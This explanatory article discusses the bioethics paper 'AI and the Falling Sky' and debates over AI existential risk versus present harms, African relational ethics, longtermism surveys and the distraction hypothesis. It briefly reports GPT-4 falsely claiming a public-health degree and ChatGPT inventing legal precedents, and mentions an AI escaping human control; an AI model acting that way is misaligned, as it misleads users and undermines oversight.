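# "AI and the Falling Sky": A Global and Relational Critique of Existential Risk Priorities

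## What does "AI and the falling sky" argue?

*AI and the falling sky* is an article on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) by five bioethicists, Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, Vardit Ravitsky and Anita Ho. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published it online on 4 April 2024 and later printed it in an issue with commentaries. The authors argue that alarm about AI destroying humanity draws attention away from the harm AI systems already do and from who gains and who loses as societies come to rely on them. They do not deny that AI could be catastrophic, but they object to how much of the debate that possibility takes up and to who leads the debate.

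Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as how to divide scarce treatment among patients. Much of the article's evidence comes from health care, though the argument also covers courts, hiring and education.

### The alarms of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest language model) for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories, among them leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

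The subject soon reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and in November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Some critics thought this attention excessive. In an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Jecker and colleagues make much the same complaint at greater length. The journal received their manuscript on 2 November, the second day of the summit.

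### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

"AI and the Falling Sky" uses "X-Risk" as short for existential risk, a concept that goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The article takes its working definition from a later text by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who define an existential risk as a global catastrophic risk that threatens either to extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life, compared with what would otherwise have been possible. They sort these risks by origin into natural events such as asteroid strikes, unintended consequences such as pandemic disease, and hostile acts such as nuclear war. Jecker and colleagues concede that the definition sets no thresholds for scope, intensity or probability, but they keep it because it is broad enough to cover many serious threats.

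Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement based mainly at Oxford University and in Silicon Valley. It aims to do as much good as possible, using the best available evidence and reasoning to decide how. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill are prominent members.

Longtermism is closely tied to the movement. MacAskill defines it as the idea that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", on the grounds that future people count and there could be a lot of them. A strong form of the view puts the long-term future above present needs. Jecker and colleagues say that accepting longtermism does not logically commit anyone to calamity thinking about AI, but they accuse longtermists of using the view to justify such thinking.

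### The hare, the lion and the four categories

The article opens with a story from the Buddhist Jātaka, the tales of the Buddha's earlier lives. A ripe bael fruit drops on a hare resting under a palm tree, and the hare thinks the Earth is breaking up. It runs, and the other hares follow, then deer, buffalo, tigers and elephants. The title refers to a version Americans know, in which Chicken Little thinks the sky is falling. Jecker and colleagues finish the story in their last paragraph, where a lion, representing the future Buddha, tells the animals not to be afraid and saves them from running into the sea and dying.

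The danger in the tale comes entirely from the panic. That makes it an awkward frame for the article, because the hare is wrong, whereas Jecker and colleagues call the odds uncertain and never claim to have shown that the people worried about AI are wrong.

Between the hare and the lion the article has two main parts. The opening part concerns the people who raise the alarm: technology leaders, who have a financial conflict of interest, and effective altruists and longtermists, whom the authors consider too narrow a group to speak for all humanity. The other part deals with what the alarm leaves out, and it ends with a table that puts AI extinction next to three other matters. In condensed form:

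| Category | Examples | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential risk | An autonomous AI system capable of wiping out humanity | Take it seriously, but do not assume that longtermism is the best response; consider fair distribution and whose knowledge counts |
| Non-AI existential risk | Nuclear weapons, antimicrobial resistance, pandemics, climate change | Take these seriously too; study how they affect one another; foster international solidarity |
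| Present harms | Biased algorithms, fabricated answers, displaced creative work, misinformation, loss of privacy | Take seriously their effects on vulnerable and marginalised groups; develop robust governance |
| X-Benefits | Rapid advances in drug development and green technology | Take the prospect seriously; weigh it together with the risks |

The paper adopts a definition of existential risk that includes both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but its example of AI existential risk covers only extinction.

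For reducing that risk, Jecker and colleagues borrow a formula from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Because the terms are multiplied, lowering any one of them lowers the risk. A safety culture among developers reduces the hazard, building safety into a system early in development reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. "AI and the Falling Sky" attaches no numbers to the formula and doesn't develop it further, so the formula is only a starting point, but it does give "take seriously" some practical content.

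Jecker and colleagues assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats. They argue that it would therefore be inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about the other risks. The risks also interact. For example, AI might speed up climate science, or its energy use might raise carbon emissions. So they favour measures that reduce several risks at once, and suggest that one could be solidarity between peoples, which they connect with the southern African idea of ubuntu.

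Two things weaken this part of the case. "AI and the Falling Sky" says that most discussions of AI existential risk conspicuously omit the other existential risks, yet the Statement on AI Risk, which it quotes, names pandemics and nuclear war. Several of the paper's own examples, such as weapons that kill millions or extreme weather that destroys whole communities, are catastrophes that would not meet its chosen definition of existential risk.

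The article calls very large possible gains from AI "X-Benefits", and its examples are mostly medical. In 2020, DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could accurately predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which matters because most drugs work by binding to proteins. Researchers using AI also found two new antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. Jecker and colleagues think such benefits are at least as likely as existential catastrophe, and warn that slowing AI could deprive people of them. They also cite a 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries, in which 54% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said these products made them nervous.

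AlphaFold and the antibiotic searches are specialised tools, and the 2023 letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Jecker and colleagues grant that a longtermist could allow such narrow applications while opposing advanced AI, but they doubt that anyone could tell in practice which research would turn out to be dangerous.

### The evidence for present harms

The article's best-documented example of present harm is a test of GPT-4 on medical cases. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, took 19 teaching cases, changed only the patient's race or gender, and asked the model for diagnoses and next steps, repeating each prompt 25 times. In seven of the cases, changing race or gender significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one case, a sexually active teenager with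 a sore throat had infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time for White patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining runs for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

Across all the cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients. Zack and colleagues also asked it to invent patients with particular diseases. When the disease was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory condition that is more common in people of African ancestry, 966 of 1,000 invented patients were Black. However, no single group did worse in every case, and in one vignette the model rated White men as the most likely to be exaggerating their pain. The test used written cases, so it measured the model's advice rather than effects on real patients.

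Being absent from the data causes a different sort of harm. Jecker and colleagues cite a comparison from the World Economic Forum's *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* (2018), in which an average household in the United States can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access, generates none. Developers who train or check a system on such data will know little about Mozambicans. The figures were already five years old when Jecker and colleagues wrote, and they measure missing data rather than any particular bad decision. They support the argument by identifying people who may get neither the benefits of AI nor a chance to correct its errors.

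Other examples are smaller. In 2023, a US federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. When a user asked GPT-4 how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health.

Jecker and colleagues cite a September 2023 *Nature* poll of some 1,600 scientists to show that such problems trouble experts. In the poll, 69% said AI tools could lead researchers to rely on patterns without understanding them, 58% that results could entrench bias, 55% that the tools could make fraud easier, and 53% that careless use could produce research nobody can reproduce. Jecker and colleagues present these answers as concern about near-term risks and "not long-term existential risk". The poll doesn't support that contrast, because it was about AI's effects on research and doesn't show how the same scientists would rank extinction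 against fraud or bias. Many also saw benefits in the tools. About 55% agreed that AI saves scientists time and money, according to Patricia Soochan, writing for the Association for Women in Science.

### Medical bias in later models

All this evidence is from 2023, and language models have changed a lot since. Researchers who have retested them for bias have found different results depending on the task.

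Newer models still produce stereotypes when they invent patients. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated that part of the GPT-4 study with two models that work through a problem before answering. They counted a disease as misrepresented if any racial group's share differed from US statistics by more than 20 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented 78% of the diseases and DeepSeek-R1 89%, compared with 67% for GPT-4. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested decisions by running 500 emergency cases under 32 social and demographic labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's.

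Other tests of clinical judgement are more reassuring. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) found ten significant differences in 216 racial comparisons and concluded that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial bias. However, they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about eleven such differences. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on pain cases, and none of their 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained significant after correction across the whole study. Their estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, so some bias there remains possible.

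Bias in medical AI therefore persists, at least in some uses, so Jecker and colleagues' general point still holds. But the GPT-4 figures don't predict how a current model will treat a given patient.

### A just transition

"AI and the Falling Sky" responds to these harms by calling for a just transition to AI-centred societies. Under this proposal, societies should spread the risks and benefits of AI fairly as they reorganise around it, with special attention to historically disadvantaged groups. Fairness has to be part of the process from the start, so a country that built an AI economy first and compensated the losers later would not meet the standard.

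The fullest account is in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a post that the five authors wrote for a BMJ blog. It calls for attention to "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and gives two examples of what would help. One is work on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms that automate decisions. The other is a shift from an "extractive" economy, which takes data from people's bodies, purchases, art and movements to feed AI systems, to a "regenerative" one, in which companies involve the people they affect, answer to them and respect the planet. The authors also want AI ethics to start from communities with direct experience of the harms. These proposals are directions more than a policy, and the authors do not say who would pay for the transition or what should happen when a fair process delays a useful medical tool.

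### "Alongside" and the sharper versions

The article's conclusion is moderate. Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens", which means taking existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns". A government could follow this proposal and still fund research on catastrophic AI risk, and many people who signed the Statement on AI Risk could accept it.

The authors were blunter on the blog. They ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?", mocking what they take to be the effect of the "doomsayers". They write that the remedy is to work with people left behind rather than look to the distant future. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release from Jecker's university, the University of Washington, goes further and accuses technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of "monopolizing global discourse".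 That wording may be the press office's own. Jecker's quoted remarks are milder, though she says that technology workers should not lead public debates on ethics.

"AI and the Falling Sky" does not ask people to stop discussing extinction, though a reader who knew only the press release would probably think the authors wanted that. The difference is partly one of tone, since the article's abstract also claims that existential risk "diverts attention away" from immediate threats. The authors offer no measurement of attention to support this claim.

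### Two commentaries from health care

Two of the commentaries in the journal extend the case to the fair distribution of medical care. In *AI diagnoses terminal illness care limits* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Fleck makes a stronger version of the claim about diverted attention. Fleck calls the focus on speculative long-term risks "ethically distracting and ethically dangerous", above all in health care, where AI is already creating real and widespread problems of justice. Fleck argues that these problems deserve immediate attention ahead of any existential risk in the distant future, not just alongside it.

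Fleck's subject, as the title indicates, is AI that identifies terminal illness and what this means for limits on care. Fleck starts with the problem of cost, borrowing the title of a book on American health care that John Knowles edited almost fifty years ago, *Doing Better and Feeling Worse*. Medicine is doing better because new technology saves and improves more lives, but people feel worse because the added costs are unsustainable, threaten the funding of other social goods and make the allocation of resources more unjust. On this view, even a medical AI that works well can create a problem of justice, a harm that Jecker and colleagues do not list.

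Hongnan Ye reads the article as a contribution to the dispute over whether to develop more powerful AI. Ye's commentary, *Address health inequities among human beings is an ethical matter of urgency* (2024), approaches that dispute from the purpose of medicine, which Ye describes as relieving suffering and ensuring health equity. Ye writes that thousands of years of effort have brought remarkable results against suffering but have fallen far short of expectations on equity. Ye uses the World Health Organization's standard for equity, that no group should bear differences in health that are unjustified, avoidable or remediable. Ye considers these inequities urgent "whether or not to develop more powerful AI", as the rest of the commentary's title puts it.

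## What do African ethics and global justice add to the argument?

*AI and the falling sky* devotes one paragraph to African ethics. Jecker and colleagues describe some values prominent in sub-Saharan Africa to illustrate how AI ethics could draw on more of the world's moral thought, and say that a full account of these values is beyond the paper's scope. The main one is ubuntu, a southern African idea that a person becomes fully human through relationships with others. Two of the five authors are affiliated with African universities, Atuire in Ghana and Jecker in South Africa.

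The paragraph follows from the proposal to reduce several existential risks at once through solidarity, which the United Nations describes as "a spirit of unity among individuals, peoples, states and international organisations". Jecker and colleagues expect solidarity to build trust, and trust to help the world respond to threats of any kind. They also suggest that closer ties among people alive today might increase concern for later generations instead of competing with it. Elsewhere in the paper, their longer argument about global justice concerns who gets to take part in AI ethics. It uses African thought as an example but doesn't depend on the details of ubuntu.

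### Community and sacrifice

Jecker and colleagues base their account of African thought on two philosophers, Kevin Behrens and Thaddeus Metz. In their summary of Behrens's 2012 article on moral obligations towards future generations, African philosophy tends to treat past, present and future generations as members of one collective, linked by "a sense of family or community". Longtermists often start from the huge number of people who could live later, but a duty to the unborn that comes from belonging to the same community need not depend on how many people are still to come.

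Metz's 2021 chapter gives African reasons why AI should not maximise utility. It argues against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Jecker and colleagues take from Metz the idea that each member of a group gains a "superlative value" by belonging to it. An African ethic of solidarity may therefore condemn imposing a sacrifice on one person to help many.

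Suppose software controls a hospital's oxygen during a shortage. Five patients will die unless they get more, while a sixth has just enough and will recover. The software could save the five by cutting off the sixth patient's supply.

A utilitarian would have the software divert the oxygen if all six patients have similar lives ahead of them, because five people would then survive instead of one. Under Metz's principle, the value of the other five lives cannot be added up to outweigh the sixth patient's. Cutting off that patient's oxygen would treat a member of the community as an acceptable loss, and it would be wrong even if fifty patients stood to gain. But if the hospital had a spare cylinder that could save either the five or the one, the principle seems to allow giving it to the five, because doing so would take nothing away from the sixth patient.

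Most work on preventing extinction resembles the spare cylinder. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities before release, for example, does not require sacrificing a living person. Funding is a harder case. According to Jecker and colleagues, MacAskill concedes that longtermism endorses moving resources away from the global poor and towards preventing existential risk. Ethicists have long disputed whether a donor who stops buying malaria nets imposes a sacrifice or only declines to help, and Metz's principle, as Jecker and colleagues report it, does not settle the question.

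Many Western philosophers would also refuse to cut off the sixth patient, because they believe nobody may use a person merely as a means. The prohibition is therefore not unique to Africa, though the African reason for it may be. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, likewise concede that relational ethics, which starts from relationships and community, is not unique to Africa, and they compare ubuntu to the golden rule. They recommend ubuntu partly for its symbolic value, because drawing on an idea from the world's poorest region would help to include that region in the debate.

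### "Family first" and the unborn

Jecker and colleagues then say that ubuntu can be understood as a "family first" ethic, which permits some partiality towards people alive now. They contrast this with utilitarianism, which permits none. They intend the contrast to count against longtermism, but it does so only if the family consists mainly of the living. Behrens's account, which they cite a few lines earlier, includes the unborn in the family too.

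Some partiality could survive this correction. People commonly feel they owe more to their own children than to great-grandchildren they will never meet, and an ethic of family could allow for that. But favouring a child does not entitle a parent to burn down the house the grandchildren will inherit. "Family first" might justify spending more on people who are sick today than a strict longtermist would spend, while still condemning a gamble with the community's survival.

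Extinction may be even worse on a relational view than on some others, because it would kill the living and also end the community and every relationship in it. This affects the paper's reply to MacAskill's comparison of longtermists with abolitionists and feminists. Jecker and colleagues object that people who never exist, because AI has eliminated humanity first, "are not wronged by never having existed". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks extinction would injure billions of possible people. It is much less convincing as an answer to someone who believes that the living share something with their ancestors and descendants, since the wrong would then lie in destroying what they share.

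The African sources therefore do not support giving extinction a low priority. They give a reason to prevent it that does not depend on the large number of people who might live in the future. They conflict with strong longtermism over how to prevent extinction and how much people alive today should give up to do so.

### Ubuntu and the rest of African thought

Neither side should claim ubuntu as a whole, though. De Vries, Giubilini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* that writers on ubuntu disagree about whether past and future humans have moral status at all, and about the standing of the individual within the community. Behrens's view is one position in this ongoing debate.

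The larger objection in this University of Cape Town article is to treating ubuntu as *the* African contribution to ethics. Academic papers now apply it to AI, big data and the environment, often as though it were a settled formula shared by all Africans. De Vries and colleagues cite African critics who reject that picture. Bernard Matolino disputes the use of ubuntu to describe what it is to be human across the continent, and Nyasha Mboti calls its definitions "consistently and purposefully fuzzy". Some African women theorists warn that the emphasis on community has protected a conservative patriarchy that silences other voices. If families and elders decide what the community wants, "family first" can harm its less powerful members.

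The Cape Town article suggests other resources, in particular the work of anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh, who holds that every person and every body of knowledge is incomplete and develops through encounters with others. On this view, it makes little sense to sort ideas into African and Western ones and then choose between them.

This criticism applies less to Jecker and colleagues than to many others, because they describe only what African philosophy "tends" to hold and claim only to illustrate a possibility. Still, their single paragraph discusses ubuntu, solidarity and "an African standpoint" more or less together, and a reader could easily conclude that Africa has one moral philosophy and that it favours the living.

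### Who takes part in AI ethics

The argument about representation begins with a thought experiment in which MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and then to consider what they would want people to do today. The exercise is supposed to capture the standpoint of all humanity. Jecker and colleagues reply that longtermism's advocates come from too narrow a group to know what that standpoint would be.

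"AI and the Falling Sky" offers two pieces of evidence about who worries about extinction. A 2022 article in *Time* described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree who lives in North America or Europe. In the United States in 2021, men made up nearly three-quarters of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and white people close to two-thirds. The workforce figures match this group only loosely, because they cover all of the country's scientific and technical jobs and don't show which workers worry about extinction.

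Their evidence about AI ethics more generally is better. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 documents that set out principles for AI. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of them, while African and South American countries did not appear. Gwagwa and colleagues specify that these countries had no representation independent of international or supranational organisations, so an African government could still have had a say through a body such as the United Nations. The survey found wide agreement on principles such as transparency and privacy, but considerable disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them, so it matters who interprets them.

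Jecker and colleagues treat the inclusion of non-Western moral traditions as a matter of epistemic justice, meaning fairness and inclusiveness in producing knowledge and in deciding whose beliefs are credible. Effective altruists and longtermists want an ethic for all humankind, so they have to consult these traditions, many of which begin with community and treat its value as basic. To leave them out is to assume that people already agree on what "good" means in "doing the most good".

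The demand also applies to how people explain disagreement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested that biomedical treatment might one day make people less biased towards what is near in time and place. Jecker and colleagues ask whose moral views need enhancing and object that this treatment would silence other views without showing that longtermism is better.

This argument is stronger on questions of value than on estimates of risk. The chance that an advanced AI system escapes human control does not depend on the age or nationality of whoever estimates it. A narrow group may overlook evidence, which is a good reason to include more people, but its estimate could be too low as easily as too high. On questions of value, such as how much the living should give up for their descendants, the answer depends partly on the views of those who would make the sacrifice. Even a full consultation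 could find that people worldwide want more done to prevent extinction.

In the 2023 Ipsos survey, nervousness about AI products was highest in mainly English-speaking countries and lowest in Japan, Korea and Eastern Europe. Jecker and colleagues take this as possible support for their view that AI ethics has a Western bias towards the negative. But some of the countries where people were least nervous are very rich, and people can be nervous about a product without expecting it to end civilisation.

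The paper only partly meets its own standard. When Jecker and colleagues describe the relational outlook of non-Western traditions, they quote Amia Srinivasan's *London Review of Books* essay on effective altruism.

### Views on catastrophe from the Global South

Some writers concerned with the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) go further and question what counts as a catastrophe. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people judge the "worst case" for AI by comparing machines with their own idea of intelligence, which differs between cultures. They think an answer informed by ubuntu would differ from that of American AI developers. They consider another worst case more realistic than a rogue superintelligence: if countries fail to agree on global rules, the interests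 of rich countries and their companies will shape how the world governs AI, and everyone else will have to live under rules and systems designed elsewhere.

Gwagwa and Mollema identify two injustices in that outcome. One is cultural imposition, in which powerful countries export their laws, platforms and assumptions, as colonial governments once did. The other is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when a group's marginal position keeps its experience out of shared understanding. A chatbot trained mostly on the Western internet could contribute to both by presenting one culture's habits of thought as neutral. As a remedy, Gwagwa and Mollema propose agreement through the United Nations on the main benefits and harms of AI, and on common procedures and standards.

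This is a good argument about who should decide, but a weaker one about extinction. Ideas of intelligence vary across cultures, and so may the ranking of disasters short of extinction, but any culture that values its own continuation would see the death of everyone as a worst case. Agreement on the main harms could therefore include extinction.

Many African writers share the complaint about exclusion. In *Whose responsibility?*, Eke, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 works on responsible AI in Africa, including 19 journal articles, 13 blog posts and 10 book chapters. They found recurring concerns about the neglect of African knowledge and values, missing data, a lack of local regulation, and too little funding and expertise. Eke and colleagues write that what counts as harm, bias, privacy or safety differs between cultures and regions. They argue for several traditions side by side,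 with no single centre, rather than an African standard that replaces the Western one. Their review doesn't measure African opinion as a whole, because they searched only for academic works in English by African scholars, plus selected reports and blogs, and interpreted the results through a theory about the lasting effects of colonial power.

Poorer countries also have reasons to worry about catastrophic AI. Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program, a research programme in Kenya, is among those who have argued this. The paper's own formula, which multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, supports the argument. An engineered pandemic or a failure of global computer networks would spread beyond the country whose AI caused it, and a state with few hospitals and little money would be less able to cope. Such a state is also unlikely to have any control over the hazard, since the companies building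 the most powerful systems are elsewhere. African governments therefore have reason to demand a place in negotiations about dangerous AI, and leaving the subject to richer countries would make their exclusion worse.

Some African concerns about AI already overlap with those of AI safety even though they are not about extinction. Gwagwa and colleagues describe United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia where African participants called for human control of technology. The participants also agreed that Africa should learn from richer countries' mistakes and settle its values before building AI systems.

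### Multigenerational bioethics

In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) try to bring the two concerns together and take the criticism of longtermism seriously. They explain that strong longtermism rests on expected utility: because future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, spending to prevent extinction has a higher expected benefit than spending on present lives. They write that, taken to an extreme, this reasoning could permit or even require people to neglect, harm or destroy large parts of today's population for the sake of enough future people. Metz's principle would forbid such treatment of people alive today.

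Law and colleagues propose a "multigenerational bioethics", which would consider future risks and present needs together and draw on various ethical frameworks. The proposal is close to the original paper's "wide-angle lens" and fits Behrens's picture of a community that spans generations. A health ministry with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each generation. The title of Jecker and colleagues' follow-up in the same issue, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), repeats the original charge.

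Two of the commentary's authors had already tested part of that charge in *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), which examined whether people with longtermist beliefs care less about the living. The researchers ran five preregistered surveys and reanalysed an earlier one, with 4,032 participants in all. Participants rated statements about influencing the future and preventing extinction from 0 to 100, for periods 1,000 to 1,000,000 years away. The researchers classed as longtermists those who scored at least 75 for the nearest period and no lower for the later ones. In most samples, between a fifth and a third of participants met this standard.

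Participants also sorted people, animals and other entities into circles of moral concern, scored from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle). Three of the surveys reported separate results for present-day outgroups, meaning people outside the participant's own social groups:

| Participants | Longtermists' average | Others' average | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | 1.74 | 1.53 | 0.32 |
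| 521 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| 1,166 | 1.78 | 1.54 | 0.34 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so longtermists showed slightly more concern for outgroups in two surveys and no clear difference in the third. Across all six studies, the effect was 0.37 for present-day people, animals and things together, and 0.77 for future ones. In the survey of 693 people, even the longtermists gave future people less moral weight than present-day outgroups.

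These results count against the idea that caring about the distant future crowds out care for strangers alive today. But they are correlations, so they do not show that longtermist beliefs make anyone more caring. A generally generous person might score high on both measures, as might someone who tends to give high ratings to everything. In their last survey, Syropoulos and colleagues controlled for several other kinds of future-mindedness and still found a link with concern for present entities, but the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in that concern.

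The surveys also don't measure priorities, which are the main point of the criticism. A participant could put everyone in the inner circle without giving anything up, and Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might have scored as longtermists if the statements had spelled out trade-offs with present welfare. The high scorers weren't necessarily members of the longtermist movement, let alone people who direct its money. Closer to policy, *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reports earlier findings that high scorers were more supportive of climate justice measures, both for future generations and for disadvantaged minorities today. But supporting a climate policy that helps both groups doesn't show which one a person would put first.

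Jecker and colleagues place hope in solidarity, and one result from the survey of 1,166 people fits that hope. Longtermists identified more strongly with all of humanity (d = 0.82), and this statistically accounted for a small part of their greater concern for future people. A feeling of obligation to future generations accounted for much more. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds in Ghana or South Africa. The participants were mostly white, the questions about national identity referred to "other Americans", and Syropoulos and colleagues say in a preprint of the article that they had not fully examined how the pattern varies between cultures.

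## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces attention to the harms AI already causes. Jecker and colleagues assert it but don't measure it. In their account, extinction makes headlines, people repeat the warnings and give them too much weight, and more immediate threats get less attention.

"Attention" could mean what individuals worry about, what newspapers and governments take up, or where money and researchers go. A person can easily worry about both biased software and extinction, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. We can therefore infer little about budgets from evidence about individuals' worries.

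The hypothesis starts from the premise that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, as Blake Richards and three co-authors point out in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They also grant that discussing a rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, but worry that such an emotive subject may backfire.

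Scarcity alone doesn't settle the matter, as Häggström explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). His argument amounts to simple arithmetic:

change in attention to present harms = change in total attention to AI's consequences − change in attention to existential risk

If total attention to AI risks is fixed, any attention that existential risk gains is taken from present harms. But alarming news may make people think harder about AI in general. If total attention grows by more than the attention to existential risk does, present harms get more attention too. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, concludes that only evidence can show which effect is larger.

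### What people worry about

The best evidence on individuals comes from three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

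One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, a question whose wording mixed up likelihood and impact. The second experiment asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The third asked all three questions.

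The existential headlines did make existential harm seem more plausible. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* risks were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
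| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments. Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

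The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted p of 0.051 is so close to the threshold that the result shouldn't be dismissed. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. However, it wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction is more accurate than their title.

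In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be odd if they were picturing everyone's death, so many of them may not have had that in mind.

Häggström reports a similar 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. So there is little sign that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or misinformation.

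Neither experiment can settle how talk of extinction affects agendas or budgets. Five headlines are very few compared with years of coverage. The control group in 2024 had also lived through the alarms of 2023, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of a few more headlines. Nobody can now survey a public that never heard those earlier warnings. People can also call every risk serious on a rating scale, whereas a minister with one free slot in the legislative calendar has to choose.

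### News coverage and political agendas

Journalists became more alarmed about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the share of articles containing the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and explicit warnings became up to three times as common. The researchers identified this language by words such as "risk" and "harm", which can refer to extinction or to a biased hiring tool. They also noticed that more writers referred to "AI risks" without specifying which ones they meant.

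*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later comparison of news coverage with academic papers, suggests that extinction hasn't come to dominate the news. It found that journalists emphasize tangible harms to society more than academics do. Malicious use was the second most common category of risk in the news and the third in academic papers. Misinformation was also more prominent in the news than in the papers, where it ranked seventh. But because the study only compares journalists with academics, it can't show how much reporting on present harms there would have been without the warnings about extinction.

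Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that international AI policy has a "visibility gap" between documented harms and speculative ones. They single out the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed common rules for AI. They concede that both were valuable for international discussion, but say that narrow technical ideas of safety and talk of catastrophe dominated them.

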